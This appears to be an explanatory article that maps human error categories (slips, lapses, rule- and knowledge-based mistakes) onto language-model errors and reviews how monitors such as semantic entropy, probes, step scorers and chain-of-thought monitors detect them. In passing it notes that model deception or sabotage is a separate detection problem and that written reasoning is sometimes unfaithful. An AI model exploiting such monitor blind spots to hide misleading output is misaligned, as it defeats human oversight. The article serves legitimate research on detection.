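# Do monitors catch AI reasoning mistakes as well as factual recall errors?

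## Slips, lapses, mistakes and the monitors meant to catch them

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, may state a false date, or it may recall the right dates and subtract them incorrectly. People cannot check every answer by hand, so developers rely in part on monitors, automatic checks that flag an output as probably wrong. Some monitors check for false or unsupported statements of fact, known as hallucinations. Others check a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before its answer. A monitor may do well on one kind of error and badly on another, and testing for this requires a classification of errors. Psychologists and engineers developed one for human errors, chiefly in the 1970s and 1980s, and it became part of the vocabulary of human reliability analysis.

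### The human scheme

Human reliability analysis estimates how much people contribute to the risk of an accident. It uses both qualitative and quantitative methods, and some high-hazard industries have developed their own, according to *Review of human reliability assessment methods* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. In the nuclear industry, the results feed into probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how likely a combination of failures is to end in an accident. Analysts assign a probability to an operator failing to open a valve, much as they do to a pump failing to start. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment*, by Chang and DeJesus Segarra, describes the method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed for this purpose. The kind of error matters because a safeguard against one kind may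 not work against another. For example, a checklist helps someone who tends to forget a step, but not someone who has picked up the wrong checklist.

In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the American psychologist Donald Norman studied errors of execution. He defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend, and examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from a personal collection. One person, counting pages at a copying machine after a recent card game, went from ten to "Jack, Queen, King". The intention was sound, but a well-practised habit took over. Norman traced slips to three sources: an intention that is too vague or rests on a misread situation, a stored action pattern that becomes active or fades when it should not, and a pattern that is triggered at the wrong moment or not at all. He also counted omitted steps as slips, such as forgetting to put water in the coffee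 maker. He did not cover faulty goals, decisions or problem solving.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer concerned with the operators of large industrial plants, distinguished three levels of performance in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (Rasmussen, 1983). Skill-based performance, such as riding a bicycle, runs smoothly and without conscious control once a person has formed an intention. Rule-based performance follows a stored rule in a familiar situation, whether learned from experience, another person's instructions or a recipe. Knowledge-based performance is needed when no rule fits the situation. The person then has to formulate the goal explicitly, devise a plan and test it, either by trial and error or against a mental model of how the system works. To show how hard it is to shift to this level, Rasmussen cited testimony from operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. During the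 accident there, they kept trying to work out which procedure to follow, although nobody had written one for the situation. The boundary between skill-based and rule-based performance is indistinct and moves with training and attention. As a rough guide, people can report the rules they follow but cannot describe how they exercise a skill.

James Reason, a British psychologist, joined these two lines of work. His interest began in the early 1970s with a slip of his own, when he spooned cat food into the teapot while a cat howled to be fed, as Darby (2014) recounts in *Error Messages*, a review of one of Reason's later books. In the chapter *Performance levels and error types*, Reason (1990) argued that dividing errors into slips and mistakes was too coarse, and used Rasmussen's levels to arrive at three basic types: skill-based slips and lapses, rule-based mistakes, and knowledge-based mistakes.

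University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course reproduces Reason's definitions. A slip or lapse results from a "failure in the execution and/or storage of an action sequence", whether or not the plan was adequate. A mistake is a failure of judgement or inference in choosing an objective or the means to achieve it, whether or not the actions then go according to plan. A single performance can therefore contain both a bad plan and a badly executed step.

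Reason's chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* gives medical examples of slips, lapses and mistakes. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who does not know that kidney disease calls for an adjustment has made a knowledge-based mistake. The chapter describes three forms of rule-based mistake: misapplying a normally good rule, applying a bad rule, and failing to apply a good one.

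These boundaries are less clear than the examples suggest. Norman counted it as a slip when a person misreads the situation and then does what would be right if that reading were correct, such as typing text into an editor that is waiting for a command. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998), a thesis on incident reports that builds on Reason, treats misclassifying the situation as the typical source of a *rule-based mistake*. Coders using these two accounts could therefore classify the same event differently.

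Deliberate violations fall outside the scheme. At Chernobyl, in Darby's summary of Reason, an unintended slip left the reactor running at too low a power, and the operators then chose to continue the test in breach of safe operating procedures. Only the slip is an error in the technical sense. Alexander leaves violations out of the aviation study because people who break a rule on purpose do not need help noticing it. The parallel for language models is deception or sabotage, where the output is deliberately misleading. Detecting that is a separate problem from detecting honest errors, and a monitor's score on one is weak evidence of how well it would do on the other.

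### Four ways to get twenty years wrong

Suppose someone asks a language model how many years passed between the first Moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall. The landing was in 1969 and the Wall fell in 1989, so the answer is 20. The table gives four faulty attempts.

| Fault | Working | Answer | In Reason's scheme | Recall or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False date | Landing 1969, Wall 1991; 1991 − 1969 = 22 | 22 | Knowledge-based mistake, or a lapse if the model has the right date stored | Factual recall error |
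| Bad subtraction | Landing 1969, Wall 1989; 1989 − 1969 = 30 | 30 | Slip | Reasoning error |
| Skipped step | Landing 1969, Wall 1989; so the answer is 1989 | 1989 | Lapse | Reasoning error |
| Wrong method | Landing 1969, Wall 1989; count both end years, 1989 − 1969 + 1 = 21 | 21 | Rule-based mistake | Reasoning error |

The wrong method is a good rule misapplied. Counting both the first and last years gives the number of calendar years that the period touches, not the time that passed. The dates and arithmetic in that attempt are all correct.

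The last two columns of the table draw different distinctions. "Slip or mistake" records whether the fault lay in the execution or in the plan and the knowledge behind it. "Reasoning or recall" records whether the model was deriving something or retrieving it. Bad arithmetic and a wrong method are both reasoning errors, but the first is a slip and the second a mistake. Recall errors divide in the same way. Reason's chapter treats the failure to produce a name one knows as a memory failure, in the same family as other lapses, whereas a person who firmly believes that the Berlin Wall fell in 1991 retrieves the date without trouble but has learned the wrong one.

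An experiment that compares bad arithmetic with false beliefs varies both where the error occurs (reasoning or recall) and what kind of error it is (a failure of execution, or a wrong method or belief). Either could explain a difference in detection rates. To isolate reasoning from recall, one would compare slips in calculation with lapses in retrieval, or wrong methods with false beliefs.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, drew a similar line between wrong answers a language model gives because it lacks the fact and wrong answers it gives despite having the fact. They asked each question six times under a neutral prompt. They counted the model as knowing the answer if it was right every time, and as ignorant if it was never right. When they changed the prompt, three small models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 24% of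 the questions they had previously answered correctly every time. These errors are the closest equivalent in a model to Reason's retrieval lapses. The ignorance category matches Reason's scheme less closely, because a model that never gives the right date might hold a false one, or might hold none and be guessing.

*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of reasoning error in a way that is close to the distinction between slips and mistakes. A calculation error is a failure to apply a procedure correctly, while a logical fallacy is the use of an invalid procedure. In the paper's example, a girl sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. A model that works out 24 for May but then writes 48 + 24 = 62 has made a calculation error. A model that answers 24, reasoning that the two-month total must halve because May's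 sales did, has committed a logical fallacy.

The analogy is weakest on intention. A slip is a departure from what someone meant to do, and people can usually report what they meant. Norman's collection of slips relied on records made immediately afterward, with as full an account as possible of what the person had been thinking. A model's chain of thought resembles such a record, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents cases, on ordinarily worded prompts, where the written reasoning does not reflect the process that produced the answer. Such cases are rare, and most chains are faithful and informative, but the exceptions mean that a monitor cannot simply assume the written reasoning shows the model's plan.

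In practice, the labels describe the working as written. If a model writes that it will subtract 1969 from 1989 and arrives at 30, the stated plan is right and the execution is wrong, whatever happened inside the network. The label is less certain for "1989 − 1969 + 1 = 21" with no explanation, because the extra 1 might come from a counting rule or be a stray symbol. It is least certain for a wrong date given alone, which looks the same whether the model lacks the fact or failed to use it.

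Reason explains slips by attention being elsewhere during a routine task, but a subtraction error in a language model need not have that cause. *A Hierarchical Error Framework for Reliable Automated Coding in Communication Research* (2025), which draws on Reason's levels to sort AI errors, similarly notes that its own layers (knowledge, reasoning and complexity) are adapted to AI and do not directly mirror human cognition. The human scheme is useful for sorting model errors, but only experiments on models can settle whether it also predicts which ones a monitor will catch.

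### What each monitor has to compare

Alexander says that detecting an error from its results requires three things: feedback about the action or its outcome, an expected result to serve as a reference, and a comparison of the two. Norman had made a similar point about slips, that a person catches one only when some monitoring process detects the gap between intention and act. An omission is harder to notice because it leaves so little to detect. With a mistake, the act matches the intention, so the comparison shows no discrepancy. According to Darby, Reason adds that it is not always obvious what the ideal plan would have been, which is one explanation of why people tend to catch their slips more readily than their mistakes.

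The same analysis applies to automatic monitors, which fall into four families according to where the reference comes from.

Repeated sampling asks the model the same question several times and checks whether its answers agree. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. One answer of 30 among nine answers of 20 stands out, but a model that always dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1991 will answer 22 every time, so there is no disagreement to detect.

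A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, the numbers its internal layers compute as it processes text. Researchers train it on activations from answers they know to be right or wrong, and it then uses the patterns it learned to classify new answers. It can catch the false date only if the activations differ detectably when the date is wrong.

Step scorers, or process reward models, score each step of a solution. They are trained on earlier solutions, often in mathematics, with a label on every step. The score should drop at a step like "1989 − 1969 = 30". A false date is harder to catch for a scorer trained mostly on algebra and arithmetic.

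A chain-of-thought monitor is a second language model that reads the first one's reasoning and reports faults in it. Wang and colleagues built theirs by giving an off-the-shelf model a prompt listing six types of unsafe reasoning. It reads each step as it appears and stops the run at the first unsafe one. The reference for this kind of monitor is whatever it can recall or work out, plus an answer key if it has one. It can redo the subtraction from the numbers given, but to check the date it must have learned when the Wall fell. If both models have learned the same false date, the monitor will miss the error.

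Bad arithmetic is the only fault in the table that a monitor can refute from the written line alone. To catch the skipped step or the wrong method, it must understand what the question asked, and to catch the false date, it needs a fact from somewhere else. We would therefore expect calculation slips to be the easiest errors for a reader to catch, and false beliefs to be the hardest for repeated sampling to catch.

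### Measuring detection

A monitor can fail by missing an error or by flagging something correct. Sensitivity is the share of errors that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of correct items that it doesn't flag. Machine learning papers often call sensitivity "recall", but here "recall" refers to memory.

Sensitivity and specificity need to be read together. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight language models look for errors in 237 physics solutions. When the monitors had no access to the correct answers, one flagged nearly everything, which gave it the highest sensitivity of the eight (0.972) but a specificity of 0.078. Balanced accuracy guards against this by averaging the two figures, with 0.5 as the chance level. The same monitor came last on balanced accuracy, at 0.525. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 0.844, with a sensitivity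 of 0.726 and a specificity of 0.961.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the monitor's threshold for raising a flag. Many monitors produce a score, and a lower threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen wrong item a more suspect score than a randomly chosen right one, and 0.5 is again chance. Fable 5's value was 0.901, so its confidence scores put such a pair in the right order about nine times in ten. A high AUROC shows that a good threshold exists, but that threshold still has to be found in advance for a new kind of question.

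Localisation is a stricter test, in which the monitor must name the step where the first error occurs. Yeadon and colleagues define exact localisation as the share of *all* faulty solutions in which the monitor flags the solution and names the right step, so a miss and a flag on the wrong step both count as failures. In the Moon landing example, a monitor that flags the subtraction in "1991 − 1969 = 22" as wrong has detected a faulty solution but failed to localise the fault, which is the date.

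These figures also depend on what the researchers count as an error. A model that dates the moon landing to 1971 and the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1991 is wrong about both dates but still correctly answers that they were 20 years apart. Flagging this response is a false alarm if only the answer is graded, but correct if the working is graded too. Yeadon and colleagues label the answer and the first false step separately for this reason.

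A monitor's usefulness also depends on how common errors are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a monitor has a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.96, about the level of Fable 5 on the physics solutions. It catches 73 of the wrong answers and misses 27. It also flags 4% of the 900 correct answers, which makes 36 false alarms. A person who reviews the 109 flagged answers will find that about two thirds are wrong. About 3% of the 891 unflagged answers are also wrong.

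In general, if *p* is the share of answers that are wrong, the share of flags that are justified is

*p* × sensitivity ÷ [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)].

If only 10 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the same monitor catches about 7 of them and raises about 40 false alarms, so roughly one flag in six is correct. In a test set like that of Yeadon and colleagues, where 107 of the 237 solutions contain an error, about 94% of flags would be correct. Researchers often build test sets with many errors, because a test with few errors gives unreliable statistics, and flags look more trustworthy in those sets than they would in ordinary use.

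Overall sensitivity can also hide differences between error types. Suppose the 100 wrong answers consist of 50 slips and 50 mistakes. A monitor that catches 48 slips and 25 mistakes has a sensitivity of 0.73, and so does one that catches 36 slips and 37 mistakes. Calculating sensitivity separately for each type is the only way to distinguish them. Specificity can't be divided by error type because correct answers contain no errors, but it can differ between tasks. For example, a monitor may raise more false alarms on correct derivations than on correct dates. A fair comparison of reasoning and recall errors therefore needs the sensitivity for each, along with the false-alarm rate on correct answers to the same kind of task.

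## How well people detect their own slips and mistakes

If mistakes are harder to notice than slips, people who check their own work should miss more of their mistakes than of their slips. Several studies, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, recorded which errors people caught and how. The difference in detection rates was wide in some studies and almost absent in others.

### Statistics problems solved aloud

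The clearest gap comes from an experiment by Allwood (1984), which Alexander summarises. Sixteen people thought aloud while solving two statistics problems, so Allwood could record their errors and when they noticed them. They noticed 69% of their errors overall. They caught 87% of execution errors, which are close to slips, but only 52% of solution-method errors, where they had chosen a wrong method. Both kinds are reasoning errors, so the experiment compares slips with mistakes and doesn't cover factual recall.

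Execution errors made up 62% of the total, method errors 21%, skipped steps 9%, and higher-level mathematical errors 5%. If these are shares of all errors, noticed or not, people caught only about a quarter of those that were neither execution nor method errors. That fits Alexander's comment that omissions seemed hard for people to detect in their own work.

Allwood distinguished three ways people detected their own errors. Some people suddenly recognised a real or suspected error, either at once or later in the work. Others noticed that a result seemed odd but could not yet say what was wrong. People also ran routine checks without suspecting anything.

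| Route to detection | Execution errors | Solution-method errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden recognition | 64% | 23% |
| Suspicion at an odd result | 22% | 26% |
| Routine check | 2% | 5% |
| Detected by any route | 87% | 52% |

The parts add up to slightly more than the totals, but sudden recognition accounts for the whole gap between execution and method errors. The two other routes caught a slightly larger share of the method errors, though they also had many more left to catch. They caught about two thirds of the execution errors that sudden recognition missed, and about two fifths of the method errors it missed.

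In an earlier and smaller study, *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, Allwood and Montgomery (1982) also had people think aloud over two statistics problems. The participants detected 25 of their 56 errors, and about half of those 25 were computation errors. Most often, they noticed that a calculation had produced an extreme value. A misplaced decimal point or a wrong formula can produce an extreme value, but either can also produce a plausible number, which is missing that sign of error. Instructions to check each substep eliminated nine errors.

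### Searching a database

Rizzo and colleagues (1987) applied Allwood's three routes to a different task. Sixteen people thought aloud while locating and combining items in a database over four sessions. They made 1,277 errors and detected 1,097 (86%). In one condition, task complexity varied between sessions. In the other, people looked for a different item each time in the same record. The figures below are from Alexander, and not every row adds up to 100%.

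| Condition | Type of error | Sudden recognition | Odd result | Routine check | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied complexity | Slips and lapses | 72% | 4% | 7% | 16% |
| Varied complexity | Rule-based mistakes | 42% | 35% | 9% | 14% |
| Varied complexity | Knowledge-based mistakes | 15% | 57% | 10% | 18% |
| Same record | Slips and lapses | 82% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Same record | Rule-based mistakes | 82% | 10% | 3% | 6% |
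| Same record | Knowledge-based mistakes | 29% | 37% | 2% | 32% |

In the first condition, people missed 16% of their slips and lapses, 14% of their rule-based mistakes and 18% of their knowledge-based mistakes, so there was almost no gap. In the second, they missed far more of the knowledge-based mistakes, but rule-based mistakes were about as easy to catch as slips. A study that pooled the two kinds of mistake would have obscured this difference between them.

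The type of error made a much larger difference to *how* people noticed it. In the first condition, they recognised most slips suddenly but noticed most knowledge-based mistakes because a result looked odd. Noticing odd results worked well enough to close the gap in detection between mistakes and slips, perhaps because a badly conceived search tends to return something visibly wrong, whereas a statistics problem solved by the wrong method may still give a reasonable-looking answer.

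Rizzo and colleagues also attributed missed slips to people being too busy working out a plan to pay much attention to carrying it out. Detection improved with practice, as people became better at using feedback and specifying what they intended to do. The table counts slips and lapses together, so we can't tell whether forgotten steps were harder to catch than wrong ones.

All these percentages measure sensitivity, the share of actual errors that people detected, and Allwood's category of sudden recognition includes errors that people only suspected. To compare people with automatic monitors, we would also need to know how often people questioned correct steps.

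### Detecting an error and putting it right

Reason's 1990 chapter *The detection of errors* starts from the view that people will keep making errors however well psychologists understand the causes, so the practical question is how many they catch. *Human Error Types* (2024), a page on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, reports that people catch an average of 86% of their own skill-based errors (slips and lapses; range 75–95%), 73% of their rule-based mistakes (50–90%) and 70% of their knowledge-based mistakes (50–80%). These ranges overlap heavily.

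Alexander attributes the first average to Reason, who calculated 86.1% from the experiments of Allwood, of Rizzo and colleagues, and of Bagnara and colleagues. This average adds little independent support because it largely summarizes the results above. The other figures are less secure because SKYbrary doesn't tie them to particular studies, though it lists Reason's book as further reading.

The gap is wider for correction than for detection. According to SKYbrary, people detect and correct about 70% of skill-based errors, 50% of rule-based mistakes and 25% of knowledge-based mistakes. Dividing these figures by the detection rates suggests that people correct about four fifths of the skill-based errors they notice, but only a little over a third of the knowledge-based mistakes they notice.

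Sellen and Norman drew a distinction in 1992 that helps to explain this. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) describes it as three stages, in which a person detects that something has gone wrong, identifies what it was, and then recovers from it. Someone who notices that 48 + 24 cannot be 62 can do all three almost at once, but someone who gets a strange result from misunderstanding the problem may get no further than detection. For an automatic monitor, flagging a solution corresponds to detection, and locating the error is a step towards identification.

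Slips can still make up a large share of the errors people miss because they are common. SKYbrary puts 61% of errors at the skill-based level, 27% at the rule-based level and 11% at the knowledge-based level. At the average detection rates, skill-based errors would account for about 45% of all undetected errors.

### Errors in everyday life and at work

In experiments like Allwood's, a researcher sees every error, including those the participant misses, but this is often not possible outside the laboratory. For *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994), Sellen asked 75 people to write down the errors they made during the day and how they had noticed them, which produced nearly 600 cases. Alexander reports that people noticed 39.5% of all the errors from the result of an action and another 11.2% from some aspect of the action itself. In 7.6% of cases a physical constraint stopped the person, as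 when a key does not fit the lock. Other people pointed out 15.6%. The remaining 26.2% were lapses, which Sellen set aside because people notice them in a different way, for example through a reminder or a sense that something is unfinished.

Such a diary cannot give a detection rate, because it omits errors that nobody noticed. The small share of recorded errors that other people caught is also hard to interpret, because the errors that people are least able to catch themselves are the most likely to be missing.

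Direct observation can give very different results. In a hospital study by Barker (1962), which Alexander also reviews, an observer recorded 93 errors by nine nurses giving medication, and the nurses noticed none of them. More than a third were omitted doses. The procedure had no cross-check, and staff attributed patients' complications to the illness or the medicine's side effects. Barker estimated that about 51,000 errors occurred a year, while staff had filed 36 reports.

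Alexander's own study used reports of this kind from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme run by US aviation authorities. Of the 1,091 reports reviewed, 245 described a crew error and how somebody detected it. Alexander classified 49 of the errors as slips, 101 as lapses and 94 as mistakes. Air traffic controllers caught most of the errors of each type. The pilots responsible caught 14% of the slips, 26% of the lapses and 19% of the mistakes, but these differences were not statistically significant.

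Detection rates did differ significantly by performance level. Pilots caught half of their own knowledge-based errors (12 of 24), compared with 19% of skill-based errors and 10% of rule-based ones. Alexander, who had not predicted this, suggests that people who are improvising know they are uncertain and look for signs of trouble, while people applying a familiar rule feel no need to.

These results are weak evidence of how easily pilots notice slips in general. Pilots often file a report to gain immunity for a violation that a controller has already seen. A pilot who dials in the wrong altitude and corrects it a second later has nothing to report. Suppose pilots made 1,000 slips and 1,000 mistakes and caught them immediately at Allwood's rates. That would leave 130 slips and 480 mistakes, so slips would make up only about a fifth of the errors that could lead to a report.

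Slips made up about a fifth of Alexander's sample, and the thesis interprets this low share as a sign that pilots catch them early. But the share would also be low if pilots made few slips. Knowing who caught the reported slips doesn't help either, because the pilots had already failed to catch those in time.

The coding is another reason for doubt. Alexander counted 150 slips and lapses but 185 skill-based errors, so at least 35 errors were coded as both mistakes and skill-based, which Reason's scheme does not allow.

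### Why a mistake can look right to the person who made it

The usual explanation is that a slip differs from what the person intended to do, whereas a mistake matches it. Blavier and colleagues, drawing on Sellen, describe a sequence of checks that starts with comparing the action to the intention. For example, a typist can feel that a finger has hit the wrong key without looking at the screen. If this check misses the error, the person may notice that the outcome differs from what they expected. If the outcome also seems right, only an obstacle or another person can reveal the error.

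People can detect a slip at any of these stages. A mistake always passes the first stage, and it may also pass the second if the person's expectation rests on the same faulty belief. For example, someone who wrongly counts both end years between the Moon landing in 1969 and the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989 will get the 21 years they expected, so the result doesn't alert them to the error.

The experiments broadly fit this account. People caught most slips through sudden recognition, but relied more on odd results to find mistakes. The second condition in Rizzo and colleagues' study fits less well, because people suddenly recognised 82% of their rule-based mistakes. Perhaps they knew the right rule by then but had picked the wrong one, so their choice conflicted with what they knew.

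Lapses also conflict with what the person intended, but a forgotten step leaves no action to compare with the intention. Blavier and colleagues describe omissions as harder to detect than any other error. Alexander's incident reports reveal how the crew caught a lapse in 36 cases, and in 17 of them it was through a routine check. Routine checks helped very little in Allwood's experiment, but a scheduled check does not depend on anyone feeling that something is wrong.

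People can catch many of their own mistakes without an outside check. Allwood's participants found half of their method errors unaided, and Rizzo and colleagues' participants found at least two thirds of each kind of mistake they made. Outside help matters most when the outcome also looks right, or when people explain away the signs that it is wrong. In 1987, Woods and colleagues combined several studies of simulated and real nuclear emergencies. According to *Behind Human Error* (1994), they found that when operators misjudged the state of the plant, it was usually other crew members with a fresh point of view who corrected the error.

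### From self-checking to a separate monitor

A language model that reviews its own answer is in roughly the same position as Allwood's participants. We expect it to find a miscalculated sum more easily than a wrong method, because it is likely to check the method against the same assumption that led it to choose that method.

A separate monitor has no intention of its own for a slip to conflict with. Doireau and colleagues (1997) studied people in this position and found that observers watching an operator noticed mistakes more easily than slips. Blavier and colleagues cite this as an exception to the general pattern, in which slips are easier to detect. The result makes sense if observers can recognise a bad plan but have to guess what the operator was trying to do. They detected only about 30% of errors overall, and did better if they were experts and saw the error as it happened.

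How much better a separate monitor detects slips than mistakes should depend on its knowledge and the text it is given. A monitor with knowledge of the right method should readily detect a wrong one. With a chain of thought, it can compare the stated plan with the execution, which it cannot do from the final answer alone. Omissions should be hard to detect with or without a chain of thought, unless the monitor checks for each step the task requires.

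The human experiments did not measure factual recall errors separately, so any prediction about them rests on analogy. A false belief should behave like a knowledge-based mistake, and often it will not produce an odd result that reveals the error. For example, a gap of 22 years between the Moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall looks as plausible as the correct 20. A retrieval lapse should be easier to detect, because a second attempt may produce a different answer.

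## Detecting errors by asking the same question many times

Monitors based on repeated sampling look for disagreement between a model's answers to the same question. They need no answer key, and some need only the model's text.

### How semantic entropy works

The best-known measure of this kind is semantic entropy. Its standard form comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), which builds on an earlier conference paper from the same Oxford group.

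The calculation has three steps. The model answers the question several times (ten in the *Nature* study), with some randomness in its choice of words. A second language model then groups the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The last step is to compute the entropy over the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread:

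SE = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

Here *p*(*c*) is the probability of group *c*, and the sum runs over all the groups. The main version estimates *p*(*c*) from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced. A simpler "discrete" version uses the share of sampled answers in each group, and performs about as well.

Suppose a model answers the question about the Moon landing and the Berlin Wall ten times. It says 20 years five times, 22 years three times and 30 years twice. The discrete version gives

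−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0, because ln 1 = 0, whether they are all 20 or all 22.

Each question gets one score, which applies to all its answers. In the example, a high score counts against the correct answer, 20, as much as against 22 and 30.

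The result also depends on how the answers are grouped. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The grouping step treated these as different answers, so the model looked uncertain when it wasn't. The step can also merge answers that do differ. OATML (2024), the Oxford group behind the method, describes in a blog post a case where it merged "brain" and "central nervous system", although the correct answer depended on the difference.

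### What the method is meant to catch

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, for 30 combinations. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

Four of the five sets were factual. The other, SVAMP, consists of elementary arithmetic word problems, but models had to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence". The average is therefore weak evidence of how the method performs on long chains of thought.

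Farquhar and colleagues targeted errors they call confabulations, which are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked about the target of a cancer drug, a model given identical instructions sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. The researchers explicitly excluded errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from its training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and deliberate deception. In a University of Oxford press release (2024), *Major research into "hallucinating" generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, Farquhar warned that the method won't catch consistent mistakes.

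According to OATML, a low score gives moderate confidence that the model has not made a "careless error", but it doesn't help if training has given the model a wrong style of reasoning or a wrong set of facts. In Reason's terms, careless errors are roughly slips and lapses, and the errors learned in training are roughly mistakes. On this account, sampling catches some errors of both reasoning and recall, and misses others of both kinds.

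### Sampling on reasoning problems

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, compared sampling with methods that need only one answer. They borrowed out-of-distribution detection from image classification, where it is meant to detect images that fit none of the classes a model was trained on. Without it, a classifier trained on cats and dogs will call a horse one or the other. They treated each word a language model produces as a classification, with the whole vocabulary as the set of classes.

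This gave them two scores, which they averaged over the response. The first, fDBD, estimates how far the model's internal state would have to move before a different word became the most likely. The second, NCI, measures how closely that state lines up with the model's stored weights for the most likely word. A low value of either suggests uncertainty.

Liu and colleagues tested two small models on three sets of problems: CSQA (multiple-choice questions about common sense), GSM8K (school arithmetic with numerical answers) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra). The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The sampling methods used three responses per question. They included semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT, which scores how far resampled responses contradict the original, and a simple measure of word overlap. Perplexity, another single-answer score, measures how low a probability the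 model assigned to its own words. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

| Method | Samples needed | Llama 3B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Qwen 7B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Several | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Several | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Word overlap | Several | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
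| Perplexity | One | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| NCI | One | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| fDBD | One | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Semantic entropy did worse than perplexity in all six columns, although it takes several times as much compute. Liu and colleagues conclude that sampling methods work less well on reasoning than on the short factual questions researchers designed them for.

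The evidence for that contrast is indirect, because they did not run the sampling methods on short factual questions. The 0.790 from the *Nature* study came from different models and ten samples per question. With three samples, the discrete version of semantic entropy can take only three values (0, 0.64 and 1.10), so it can rank answers only coarsely. But more samples may not have helped much, since SelfCheckGPT stayed between 0.66 and 0.67 on AQuA with Llama whether it used three, five or ten samples.

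The table also shows that sampling methods did not fail on mathematics in general. SelfCheckGPT came within two points of the best score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, for both models, but did much worse on CSQA, which involves no calculation.

### Detection after a chain of thought

A more direct test keeps the questions the same and changes only whether the model reasons before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on four open models: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral 7B, and a version of Llama trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

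A pilot experiment on multiple-choice questions left out the largest model. Its detector was the probability that each model gave to its chosen option. The table shows results for two of the models, with and without a prompt to think step by step.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy without → with reasoning | AUROC without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC-Challenge (science) | 91% → 98% | 0.86 → 0.77 |
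| Llama 3.1 8B | CommonsenseQA | 90% → 95% | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU (academic subjects) | 81% → 92% | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | ARC-Challenge | 67% → 88% | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | CommonsenseQA | 59% → 72% | 0.73 → 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | MMLU | 55% → 77% | 0.72 → 0.64 |

Accuracy rose in every row and detection fell. A selection effect could explain part of the drop in detection. On ARC-Challenge, reasoning removed about three quarters of Llama's errors. If those were mostly low-confidence errors, the remaining errors would be harder to detect on average, even if reasoning hadn't made any individual error harder to detect.

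The main experiment covered three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, PopQA and HaluEval) and a set of news articles to summarise. Cheng and colleagues combined these with the four models, three styles of reasoning prompt, eight detectors and two ways of grading answers, for 768 comparisons. AUROC fell in 440 of them (57%), which is not far above the half that would fall if reasoning made no difference and the changes were random. A separate test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, gave mixed results.

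Cheng and colleagues report that detectors based on consistency between samples held up better than those that ask the model to rate its own output, but their counts only partly support this. AUROC fell in 48 of 96 comparisons for EigenScore, which measures how far apart the sampled answers lie in the model's internal representation. It fell in 56 of 96 for the version of SelfCheckGPT that looks for contradictions, about the same as the overall rate, and in 68 of 96 for the version that asks a model whether the samples support the answer.

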